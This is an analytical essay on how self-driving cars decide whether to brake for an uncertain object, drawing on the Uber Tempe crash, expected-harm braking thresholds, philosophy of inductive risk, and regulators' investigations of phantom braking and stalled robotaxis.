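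Removing the hold would have achieved little unless Uber had also relaxed its limits on braking, according to a rough estimate from the recorded speeds. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the hold began. If it had braked immediately within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because those limits allowed braking to build up only slowly. Police found that the car could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. If it had braked that hard, after 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take effect, it would have hit her at about 14 mph.

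The rule against braking merely to soften a collision is harder to defend than the hold. A hazard still present after a second of checking is less likely to be a false alarm than it was at the start, yet the car braked less if it could no longer avoid the collision. Ladkin (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a comment written from press coverage before the report came out, thought there were sound technical reasons to suppress some braking, because frequent needless braking would probably cause rear-end collisions. NTSB investigators also accepted that a brief hold might be reasonable in a system under development, but they objected to combining it with a rule against braking hard when a collision was unavoidable.

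The operator was a poor safeguard. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and they named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. They listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the fact that the woman crossed away from a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by drugs. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the footage, and about five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

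Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system slowed the car enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them, and the car hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. An independent braking system might have saved her even though the main software did not identify her reliably. Volvo's system also used labels, though, since it was designed to recognise pedestrians and cyclists.

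### Keeping the track when the label changes

The crash supports part of the label-free argument. Uber's software discarded the woman's track each time it relabelled her, so its estimate of her movement depended on a label it couldn't settle. Ladkin pointed out that this kept the car from following any rule to react to an object on a collision course, whatever the object was. Such a rule needs only the object's position and velocity, which the car can measure without a label.

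But the software already had a simple version of the label-free rule, because it treated even an object labeled "other" as an obstacle once it was directly in the car's path. By the time she was in the path, it was too late to stop within Uber's braking limits. To react earlier, the car had to predict that she would keep walking. It could have done so if it had consistently labeled her a pedestrian.

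After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep each object's history and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It removed the one-second hold, let braking build up four times as fast, and allowed hard braking to make a collision less severe. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second operator back in the car, and installed a camera that detected when the driver looked away. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false hazards, though by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

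Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through its newer software, which labelled the woman as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This doesn't show that keeping the track would have been enough, because the newer software also got the label right and, as NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes, included other changes.

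Keeping the track would probably have been enough in Tempe, because the woman was steadily crossing the road and the car had more than five seconds of measurements. It would help much less with a child standing at the kerb. That child's track is a series of identical positions, just like the gnome's, so the car can't tell from it that the child may step out. A straight-line projection also fails if a child turns round to fetch a ball.

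The software must also link successive detections of the same object. In Tempe, lidar detected the woman 0.4 seconds after radar did, and the software treated her as a new object.

Labels matter more the further ahead the car has to predict. According to Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*, Zoox predicts the paths of vehicles, people and animals up to eight seconds ahead, during which a car at 30 mph travels 107 metres. Over that time, present velocity is a poor guide to the path of anything that can choose to change course. Even a broad category may not be enough. Motional, another developer of automated vehicles, describes a vehicle approaching quickly from behind, whose speed and type don't show whether it is an ambulance or a driver in a hurry. Similarly, the label "pedestrian" does not distinguish a four-year-old at the kerb from an adult.

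A label can also make prediction worse by ruling out the right answer, as when Uber's software predicted that a bicycle in a lane would travel along it. Labels are safer when they add possible movements to the ones that the object's past motion suggests. The car would slow down for a child at the kerb because children may step out, but it would still react if something it had labelled as a vehicle was crossing the road.

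### How newer systems combine the two

Current systems use both approaches. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) describes a system in which one layer of software identifies and tracks familiar things such as vehicles and pedestrians. Another layer, the Remainder Explainer, checks whether any sensor data the first has not accounted for comes from a physical obstacle. Near El Paso, it detected a charred trailer that was partly blocking the lane and was unlike anything in its training, and the truck drove round it. Aurora's earlier system tracked moving objects that it could not identify and predicted their paths.

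Zoox has a backup collision check that does not need to identify the obstacle. According to Zoox (2026), the check uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the main system's planned path is safe, and intervenes if it is not. A Zoox job notice, *Software Engineer* (2026), says that this perception applies both geometric algorithms and deep learning to raw sensor data. That makes the check less likely to repeat the main system's mistakes. But it looks for imminent collisions along the intended path, so the main system still has to slow down early for a child at the kerb.

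According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), separate software checks the paths the company's driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that risks a collision.

Researchers also combine the two in a single map by giving every occupied cube a label. This can bring back the original problem. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* that these maps can miss or misread objects unlike those in their training data. Their method adds a score for unfamiliarity, but it separated unknown objects from familiar ones only moderately well, with a result of 65.5% on a measure where guessing would get 50%. If the software labels the cubes that contain a gnome as road, a planner that relies on the labels may drive the car through them. Storing occupancy separately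 from the label would prevent that mistake.

Aurora's layer for unknown objects still has to estimate what they are like. It gives each one an avoidance score based on size, likely material and movement, so that a truck avoids a cinder block but doesn't swerve for a small plastic bag. Aurora also shows its software identifying a tumbleweed as soft enough to run over if the truck can't change lanes. Aurora's examples are all successes, and it gives no error rates for the score. If the knee-high shape is a crouching child, mistaking it for a paper sack could kill the child, whereas mistaking paper for concrete would cause a needless stop.

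## How sure must the car be before it brakes?

Failing to brake for a child can do far more harm than braking for a harmless object, so the car should often brake hard even when the shape is probably harmless. A short formula gives the minimum probability of a child at which the car should brake hard.

### The braking threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the shape is a child. Braking hard has an expected harm *C*, which comes mostly from the chance that the van behind runs into the car. Driving on does harm *L* if the shape is a child and *d* if it is something trivial. The expected harm of driving on is each of these harms multiplied by its probability, and the car should brake when the total is greater than *C*:

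*pL* + (1 − *p*)*d* > *C*

Rearranging this gives the braking threshold on the right-hand side:

*p* > (*C* − *d*) / (*L* − *d*)

If hitting the trivial object does no harm, *d* is zero and the threshold is *C*/*L*. If killing a child is 100,000 times as bad as a hard stop, the car should then brake whenever the chance of a child is above 1 in 100,000. If *d* is greater than *C*, the threshold is negative and the car should brake whatever the shape is. The label-free rule works in exactly this case, and a heavy concrete ornament may be an example.

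The formula assumes that braking always saves the child. If braking saved only one in ten of the children the car would otherwise kill, the threshold would be ten times as high, or 1 in 10,000. That is still very low, which counts against Uber's rule in Tempe that the car should not brake hard merely to soften an impact. The rule would make sense only if a softer impact saved almost nobody, or if hard braking were far more dangerous than this example assumes.

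Doctors face the same problem when they must decide whether to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic medical threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Substituting *B* = *L* − *C* and *H* = *C* − *d* gives the car's formula. The paper also adds a weight for the decision-maker's values, so that someone who counts the harms of treatment double has twice the threshold. Few clinicians use the model, partly because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice, and passengers may find a car's threshold just as odd.

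### A worked example

These numbers are only illustrative. Let *L* be 1, for one death, and let *d* be zero. Let *C* be 0.00001, which means one death per 100,000 hard stops, or injuries that are equally bad in total. The threshold is then 1 in 100,000.

Suppose that one in 10,000 small upright shapes in the lane is a child, and that the classifier correctly identifies 99% of children and 99% of harmless objects. Among a million such shapes, 100 are children, and the classifier flags 99 of them and misses one. It also wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless objects as children.

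A flagged shape is therefore a child about 1% of the time (99 out of 10,098). That is nearly 1,000 times the threshold, so the car should brake, even though 99 out of 100 of these stops will be phantom braking. An unflagged shape is a child about one time in a million (1 out of 989,902), which is a tenth of the threshold, so the car should drive on.

If it is right to add up harms to different people, braking only for flagged shapes is the best of the simple policies. Over the million shapes, it would cause about 1.1 deaths, including that of the missed child. Never braking would kill 100 children, and braking hard for every shape would cause ten deaths from the stops themselves.

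Without a classifier, the car should brake for every shape, since even a 1 in 10,000 chance that the shape is a child is above the threshold for braking. A classifier allows the car to keep driving when it labels a shape harmless, so the most important question is how far the car can trust that label.

### What changes the answer

In this example, the car's decisions stay the same for any *C* between about one death per million hard stops and one per 100. If *C* is lower, the car should also brake for unflagged shapes, and if it is higher, the car should not brake even for flagged ones. A rough estimate of *C* is therefore enough if the classifier gives only two answers. If it gives a finely graded score, some shapes will fall close to the threshold, and the accuracy of the estimate matters more.

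The base rate is the share of objects the car meets in its lane that are children. It doesn't affect the threshold, but it changes *p*, sometimes enough to reverse the decision.

| Share of shapes that are children | Chance that a flagged shape is a child | Chance that an unflagged shape is a child | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (perhaps a freeway) | 1 in 101,000 | 1 in 990 million | Drive on for both |
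| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 102 | 1 in 990,000 | Brake for flagged shapes |
| 1 in 1,000 (perhaps outside a school) | 1 in 11 | 1 in 99,000 | Brake for both |

The best cut-off for a medical test also depends on how common the disease is. In *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, Kaivanto and Steel (2019) worked out the best cut-off for a tuberculosis test in several countries. They kept the test's accuracy and the weight given to each kind of error the same. In the US, where the prevalence was 0.05%, the best cut-off flags 1.6% of healthy people and catches 14% of those with the disease. In Zambia's Lusaka province, where the prevalence was 0.87%, it flags 78% of healthy people and catches 96% of those with the disease.

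Kaivanto and Steel add that using the general population's cut-off for a high-risk group, such as prisoners, can amount to placing a lower value on their lives. A car that used the same cut-off outside a school as on a freeway would be open to the same objection. But using local base rates also raises an ethical problem, because the same software gives a child less protection in places where children are rare.

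Poor calibration is more dangerous because the planner has no sign that anything is wrong. The best detectors that Li, Chen and colleagues tested missed about 26% of children in single images. If the classifier in the example missed that many, about one in 38,000 unflagged shapes would be a child. The car should then brake, but a planner still using the figure of one in a million would drive on. Once the classifier misses about 10% of children, its all-clear is no longer enough to justify driving on.

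Calibration matters here only at very low probabilities. A car that brakes at 1 in 100,000 will brake whether the pedestrian score is 0.81 or 0.55, but correcting a score from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 would make it brake. Engineers would need several hundred thousand unflagged shapes to check such low probabilities directly. Testing the classifier on children and combining the miss rate with a separate estimate of the base rate is much easier. About 30 independent cases without a miss would show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate was below 10%, and about 300 would show that it was below 1%. The children in the test would have to resemble those the car will meet, including ones who are crouching or half hidden.

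The mix of training images can also distort the probabilities. Suppose one in ten of the small shapes in the training images was a child, but only one in 10,000 on the road is. A score of 0.5 that was well calibrated on the training images would then mean a probability of only about 1 in 1,100 on the road. If an engineer forgot to correct for this, the car would brake too readily.

### Slowing down to look again

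The car can also slow gently while its sensors collect more data. In the running example, a car with the braking limits of Uber's test vehicle can hold its speed at 30 mph for one second to collect data, then brake and still stop about five metres short of the shape.

If the car instead slows at 2 m/s², roughly as a driver does when approaching a red light, it can watch the shape for two seconds and still have the same margin. By then the car is travelling at 21 mph, the shape is 17 metres away, and the car needs about 12 metres to stop. With the camera assumed earlier, a half-metre shape is 58 pixels tall at that distance, up from 25.

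Suppose that slowing like this does a hundredth of the harm of a hard stop, and that the classifier's second answer is also right 99% of the time, independently of its first. With the same *L* and *C* as before, the best action depends on the chance of a child after the first look:

- below about 1 in 5 million, drive on;
- between about 1 in 5 million and 1 in 1,000, slow and look again;
- above about 1 in 1,000, brake hard at once.

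The car should therefore slow down for an unflagged shape. When the chance of a child is one in a million, slowing has about a fifth of the expected harm of driving on, which was already better than braking hard. For a flagged shape, where the chance is about 1 in 100, the car should still brake hard immediately, because the risk that the second look misses the child is too great. Assuming that the two looks make independent errors is optimistic, though. If the second look repeats the first one's mistakes, slowing helps less, although it still shortens the stopping distance.

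*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives a similar pair of thresholds for doctors. A doctor should withhold treatment when the disease is unlikely enough, treat at once when it is likely enough, and order a test in between. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test as well as those of the treatment.

Google patented a version of this idea for cars. *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015) describes a car that acts to improve its sensor data, for example by changing speed, moving within its lane or zooming in with a camera. The software compares the expected gain in information with the risk of the action. If the risk is too high, the car can try a smaller version of the action, such as slowing down less.

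Engineers often model this kind of problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The model includes the possible states of the world (a child in the lane, a sack in the lane), the actions the car can take, and a reward or penalty for each result. "Partially observable" means that the car can't observe the true state directly and must infer it from sensor readings. The software therefore assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities, called its belief, with every reading. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. The belief therefore holds all the useful information from earlier readings, and the car doesn't need to store them.

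A policy assigns an action to every belief the car could have. The best policy has the lowest expected loss over the whole approach to the shape, so it accounts for what the car will learn on the way. The simple braking threshold does not, because it compares only two actions at a single moment.

Roff expected automated vehicles to rely heavily on POMDPs but pointed out two limits. Exact solutions take too much computing for complicated scenes, so designers use approximations and lose the guarantee that the car will choose the best action. Designers also have to specify the rewards, including how to trade one aim, such as passenger comfort, against another. They must decide how bad it would be to hit a child before a POMDP can work out when a second look is worthwhile.

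### Deciding that a shape is harmless

Philosophers of science had a similar argument about values long before anyone applied it to cars. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
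4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared a test for a lethal ingredient in a drug with a check on a batch of belt buckles. People rightly demand much more certainty about the drug. The chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis later became known as inductive risk.

"The shape is trivial" is a hypothesis of this kind. Being 99.9% sure of it is enough for a city counting litter, but far too little for the car in the worked example, because the remaining 0.1% chance of a child is 100 times the braking threshold.

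In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argued that these judgements enter well before anyone accepts a conclusion. One example is a 1978 study of whether dioxin causes liver cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. On the third, seven experts could not readily agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every borderline case harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin, whereas calling them all cancerous may cause needless regulation.

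The people who label training images for cars face the same choice with a blurred shape 25 pixels tall. If they mark doubtful shapes as harmless, the classifier learns to give similar shapes a low probability of being a child. Their judgement therefore affects *p* before the planner compares *p* with any threshold.

Training can also add a value judgement by default, even when all errors are weighted equally. A Prindle Institute article (2021) reports the philosopher Karaca's point that developers can weight all errors the same in training or weight some more heavily than others. A system that minimises equally weighted errors calls a shape a child only when *p* is above one half. If the car brakes only for shapes with that label, its braking threshold is also one half. According to the formula, this treats a needless stop as half as bad as killing a child.

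Kaivanto and Steel call this inference reverse engineering. It shows which values would justify a setting, without showing that anyone held them. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg thinks some arguments conclude too quickly from the limits of evidence that machine learning involves values, because designers also have reasons that concern only accuracy. But Sterkenburg agrees that other values inevitably influence how designers put those reasons into practice.

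### Can perception software leave the values to the planner?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejected Rudner's first premise and argued that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide what to do about it. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The probability that the batch is safe might be high enough to inoculate pet monkeys but too low to inoculate children. A scientist who only accepts or rejects the batch can't serve both the vet and the children's doctor. Always applying the stricter standard doesn't solve this, because it is too strict for the monkeys.

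The probability of a child at which hard braking becomes worth the risk, *C*, depends on the traffic behind the car. Suppose the shape has a one-in-a-million chance of being a child. If a van is close behind, *C* might be 1 in 100,000, so the car should drive on. If the road behind is empty, *C* might be 1 in 10 million, so the car should brake hard. The planner can make the right choice in both cases if the perception software passes on the probability. If the planner receives only the label "bag", it can't distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of a child from a one-in-1,000 chance. The perception software has then accepted a hypothesis in Rudner's sense, using one standard for both roads.

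So Jeffrey's proposal is a good rule for designing the software, but following it takes more than adding a number to the label. Engineers who set a detector to discard low-scoring boxes have decided that some possible children are not worth reporting. Rounding can have the same effect, since a probability below 1 in 200 becomes zero at two decimal places. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends a version of Rudner's conclusion partly by arguing that the form in which advisers must report their results forces them to make value judgements. Perception software also has to use some format, but engineers can choose a much more precise one than a human adviser could.

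Rudner had anticipated the proposal and objected that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that the objection was among the most serious difficulties for the view. Douglas raises the more practical problem that decision-makers can't allow for risks that scientists took earlier and never reported. For example, a planner that receives a probability of one in a million can't correct for how people labelled the blurred images behind it. Passing on probabilities keeps the choice of *L* and *C* out of the perception software, but it can't remove every value judgement from *p*.

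### Google's risk table

The Google patent gives an example of how a planner could use such weights. A car is stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of a traffic light, and the car could move into the left-hand lane to see better. The software gives each bad event a magnitude, a kind of severity weight, and multiplies it by the event's probability. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) reproduces the patent's table.

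| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Vehicle in the left-hand lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Camera loses information it has now | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses information it has now | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
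| Move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% if planned, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

If the car isn't planning to turn right, the penalties for moving add up to 8. Knowing the colour of the light is worth 100, and moving raises the chance of reading it correctly from 60% to 90%, a gain of 30. The net score is 22, above the example's minimum of 10, so the car moves. If it is planning to turn right, the penalties add up to 58, which outweighs the gain, so it stays where it is.

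Goodall warns that the numbers are only examples and may not match those used in any real car. They still show how easily such a table can contain a strange judgement. Spoiling a planned turn has a penalty of 50, the same as a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian. Few people would accept that trade if asked directly. Teller and Lombrozo (2022) later obtained another patent with the same title for Waymo, but a patent is not evidence that Waymo's cars work this way.

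Goodall argues for risk management, meaning weighing the probability and severity of each outcome, partly because it lets people find such a judgement. After a crash, investigators could trace the calculation and change a weight that seemed wrong. This advantage depends on explicit weights, so it largely disappears when a single trained model produces the car's plans.

Goodall also argues that risk management always gives the car an action to take, whereas fixed rules can conflict and leave it with none. The car might then stop, which is often dangerous on a fast road. Rules that ignore probability can also produce reckless driving. Goodall discusses Gerdes and Thornton's proposal that a car should prioritize avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. Such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of avoiding another vehicle, even if slowing down would make the collision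 much milder.

### Putting a price on a death

To compare deaths with delay or damage, planners need a common unit. Governments often use the value of a statistical life, which is what they are willing to spend on safety for each death they expect to prevent. In 2015, the US Department of Transportation set this value at $9.4 million, as Goodall reports, and valued travel time at $13.30 per person per hour.

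With these figures, ten seconds' delay for one passenger costs about four cents. If delay were the only harm from braking, the threshold would be about 1 in 250 million, and the car should brake for almost anything that might be a child. The illustrative *C* of 0.00001 deaths is equivalent to $94, so almost all of it must come from possible injuries and deaths.

Goodall doubts that the $9.4 million figure applies when someone is almost certain to die. Paying that amount doesn't entitle anyone to kill somebody, and most people don't consult the figure when deciding whether to rescue trapped miners. Goodall suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely, instead of staying constant.

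The suggestion would make little difference for the knee-high shape, because the car brakes at such a low probability that it would do so long before a child's death was nearly certain. It matters more when every available action is likely to kill someone. But giving less weight to small risks could allow more deaths in total if the car takes those risks very often.

### Can a child's life ever be traded?

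Any driving carries some risk of killing a child. Even passing a parked van adds slightly to that risk at any speed, since a child may be behind it. Some people will object to the whole calculation on the ground that nobody may trade a child's life against anything. Taken literally, this forbids any action that adds to the chance of killing a child, whatever the benefit, so the car could not move at all.

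The formula gives the same result. As *L* grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero, so the car must brake for any shape that could be a child. But braking may also violate the rule, because it could kill a child in the van behind. If every child's death is infinitely bad, any chance of one is infinitely bad too, so under the rule a 1% chance of killing a child is no worse than a one-in-a-million chance.

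The car could instead ignore the probabilities and choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Statisticians call this the minimax rule. Jeffrey accepted that maximum caution is sometimes right but described the rule as extreme pessimism, because it amounts to playing against a hostile opponent who knows what one fears most. Here the rule may not even protect the child. A car following it could drive on, because the worst result of driving on is one dead child, while braking might at worst kill a whole family in the van.

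A more modest version of the objection is easier to defend. It would forbid designers to count comfort or a few seconds' delay as reasons against braking for a possible child, and it would never let the car simply drive on when the probability of a child exceeded a set limit. The car could still move, because the limit would be greater than zero. The ban on counting delay would make little difference, since delay contributes almost nothing to a reasonable *C*. The ban on counting comfort would stop a company from raising the threshold to give passengers a smoother ride. But a limit that ignored the danger of braking could kill people in the van, so whoever set it would need to know how often hard stops injure someone.

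## When stopping does harm

The philosopher Patrick Lin argued early in the technology's history that a self-driving car can't deal with every emergency by braking. Braking hard can be dangerous on a wet road or when another driver is close behind. It may be safer to steer around an obstacle or, if it is small enough, drive over it. Lin expected the reply that braking works in most emergencies and so does more good than harm overall, but he doubted that this calculation settles the ethical question. The reply also relies on what happens in the average emergency, and a car with rear-facing sensors can often detect when its own situation is different.

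Driving over an object can also be dangerous if the car doesn't know what it is. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reported that one Waymo car drove over a lit firework and caught fire. The knee-high shape is too tall to drive over anyway.

Sudden braking can injure people in the car or behind it. A stopped car may endanger or block other people, or keep a passenger somewhere they need to leave.

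### Rear-end crashes

Other vehicles hit Uber's test cars far more often than the test cars hit them. NTSB investigators obtained company records of 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the test car, 25 times from behind and eight times along the side. In only two did the test car hit something. One hit a bent bollard, and the other hit a parked car after the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle. In the remaining two, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped car.

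These counts don't show that the cars braked when they shouldn't have. They leave out how many of the 25 cars were braking at the time, how hard, and for what. A driver can run into a car waiting at a red light as well as one that has just stopped for a shadow. The counts also include no comparison with human drivers on the same streets. And if a van hits a car that stopped hard for a real child, that crash is counted the same way as one that follows a phantom stop.

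A rear-end crash after a false alarm doesn't prove that the braking threshold was wrong, since even the best policy in the earlier worked example caused many needless stops.

The number of injuries per hard stop would be more useful, and an investigation of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, allows a rough estimate. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) covers 7,632 hard-braking events, which the agency selected by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". NHTSA found that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured someone. That is one crash for every 763 hard stops and one crash with an injury for every 1,908.

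At those rates, the 10,098 hard stops in the worked example would cause about 13 crashes and five injuries, while saving 99 children. The example sets *C* at one death per 100,000 hard stops, which would match Cruise's record if an average injury were about a fiftieth as bad as a death.

But four injuries are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 750. Many of Cruise's hard stops probably had nobody close behind, so a stop with a van near the bumper is likely to be riskier than average. All four injury crashes involved a vulnerable road user, meaning someone with no vehicle body around them, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist. *C* would probably be higher if a motorcycle were following the car instead of a van.

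### Investigations of phantom braking

US regulators have looked into needless hard braking by several makers, with very different results.

| Maker | Vehicles | Crashes | Injuries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 1,194 robotaxis | 10 | 4 | Closed in August 2024 after a recall |
| Zoox | 258 automated vehicles | 4 | 3 | Closed in March 2025 after a recall |
| Tesla | 695,000 cars with driver assistance | None identified | None identified | Closed in June 2026 without a recall |
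| Honda | CR-V and Accord models | 47 possibly related | 93 incidents possibly related | Moved to a fuller analysis in April 2024 |

Braking by Zoox's cars may have caused the kind of crash it was meant to prevent. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024) describes two collisions in which the car had braked for a road user beside or behind it. According to NHTSA's recall notice (2025), the software could brake hard when a motorcyclist came up fast from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. Braking in front of a fast motorcyclist makes a collision more likely. Zoox admitted that its software may have wrongly predicted a collision, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). It had updated all the affected vehicles by November 2024.

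Cruise's recall also involved road users behind the car. Its software could brake unexpectedly if it mispredicted the path of someone following closely, if that closeness made its sensors less precise, or if it reacted wrongly to a supposed risk ahead. This complicates the idea that a car should adjust its braking to the traffic behind, because the car has to predict what the following driver will do, and a bad prediction can itself cause a needless stop.

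NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts about 25,900 Teslas with reports of sudden slowing, typically by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. Many drivers described sunny conditions with shadows on the road and no vehicle ahead. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed. Reports had also fallen, from 45 in 2024 to three in the first half of 2026.

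The Tesla result is only modestly reassuring about robotaxis. The Teslas slowed without stopping, and drivers usually cut the false alarm short by pressing the accelerator, but a Level 4 car has no driver to do that.

Honda's case concerns automatic emergency braking, and NHTSA received far more reports of harm. Many of these are owners' allegations, and some dealers told owners that the braking was normal. The reports cover 93 vehicles with injury incidents and 47 with crashes. If they are right, at least 46 vehicles had an injury without a crash, presumably because the braking hurt someone inside.

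### Injuries to the car's own passengers

In February 2020, a driverless shuttle travelling at only 7.1 mph in Columbus, Ohio, stopped so abruptly that a passenger fell from her seat. Smart Columbus (2020), the regional programme that ran the service, traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering, so there was no obstacle to avoid.

Smart Cities Dive (2020) reported that NHTSA suspended 16 of the shuttles in ten US cities. The manufacturer, EasyMile, called the stop "the safest response". Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the shuttles could still run without passengers, which EasyMile took as a sign that NHTSA considered them safe for other road users.

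That defence shows how a designer can fail to account for the passengers. When a vehicle stops suddenly, an unbelted passenger keeps moving at the vehicle's previous speed, about three metres per second in Columbus, until they hit the floor or another seat. In May 2020 NHTSA set conditions for the shuttles' return, including seatbelts and more instructions for passengers. Smart Columbus expected its own adjustments to reduce sudden stops but not prevent them all.

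For the knee-high shape, *C* should therefore include harm to the people in the car as well as those in the van. It will be lower if everyone is wearing a seatbelt and higher if, say, a frail passenger is leaning forward. A car can check that seatbelts are fastened before it sets off, which does far less harm than making it slower to brake for a possible child.

### Standing in the wrong place

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other cars to swerve round them. Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three of the cars hindered emergency services, delaying one ambulance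 by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But a car that was unsure could request a confirmation check first. The power cut caused so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. The counts of stalls and crossings suggest roughly one stall for every five successful crossings, though some of the stalls happened away from intersections.

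Many people would also want a car to stop and ask for a second opinion about the knee-high shape, and for one car on a quiet street that is usually sensible. In San Francisco, the waiting caused the harm, and each extra request made the other cars wait longer. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. It has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively.

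At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised to the city's supervisors and described further changes, including a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to tell them how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it had per car. Without those numbers, the city can't easily tell whether the same thing would happen again. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted that the power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, and warned that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze after an earthquake, flood or fire.

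Cars have also blocked roads on more ordinary days. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, some Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and held up traffic, according to Popa. In its July letter to developers, quoted in NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the regulator complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, including by blocking ambulances and firefighters. It pointed out that human drivers who do this can be fined or even jailed.

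In response, Texas now requires licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, 2026, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*). California will penalise companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The 40-minute ambulance delay would exceed that limit, but a 20-minute delay would not, even though that is a very long time for someone whose heart has stopped.

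### Where can a car safely stop?

An automated driving system that can't safely continue must bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the lowest risk it can reach in the circumstances. That risk may still be high. Stopping in the lane is quick and relies little on faulty equipment. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to find a space and cross other people's paths to reach it, perhaps with a failed camera.

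On a 30 mph street with good visibility, a stopped car with its hazard lights on is mostly a nuisance. On a freeway, a driver approaching at 65 mph needs more than 100 metres to stop, assuming 1.5 seconds to react and firm braking, and may see the stationary car too late. Stopping on a rail crossing is worse, because a train can't steer around a stopped car and may need a kilometre or more to stop. A self-driving car should therefore not enter a crossing until there is room for it on the far side.

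Documented harm from cars stopped in fast traffic is harder to find than this reasoning might suggest. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported that California banned Waymo's driverless cars from state highways in November 2026 after traffic incidents, but the ban doesn't by itself show that stopped cars caused those incidents. In its Cruise investigation, NHTSA concluded that the danger from a stalled car depended heavily on where it stood and whether its hazard lights made it easy to see. None of the stalls it reviewed led to a crash or an injury. But crash records are a poor guide to the harm stopped cars cause, because they don't include patients who waited longer for an ambulance.

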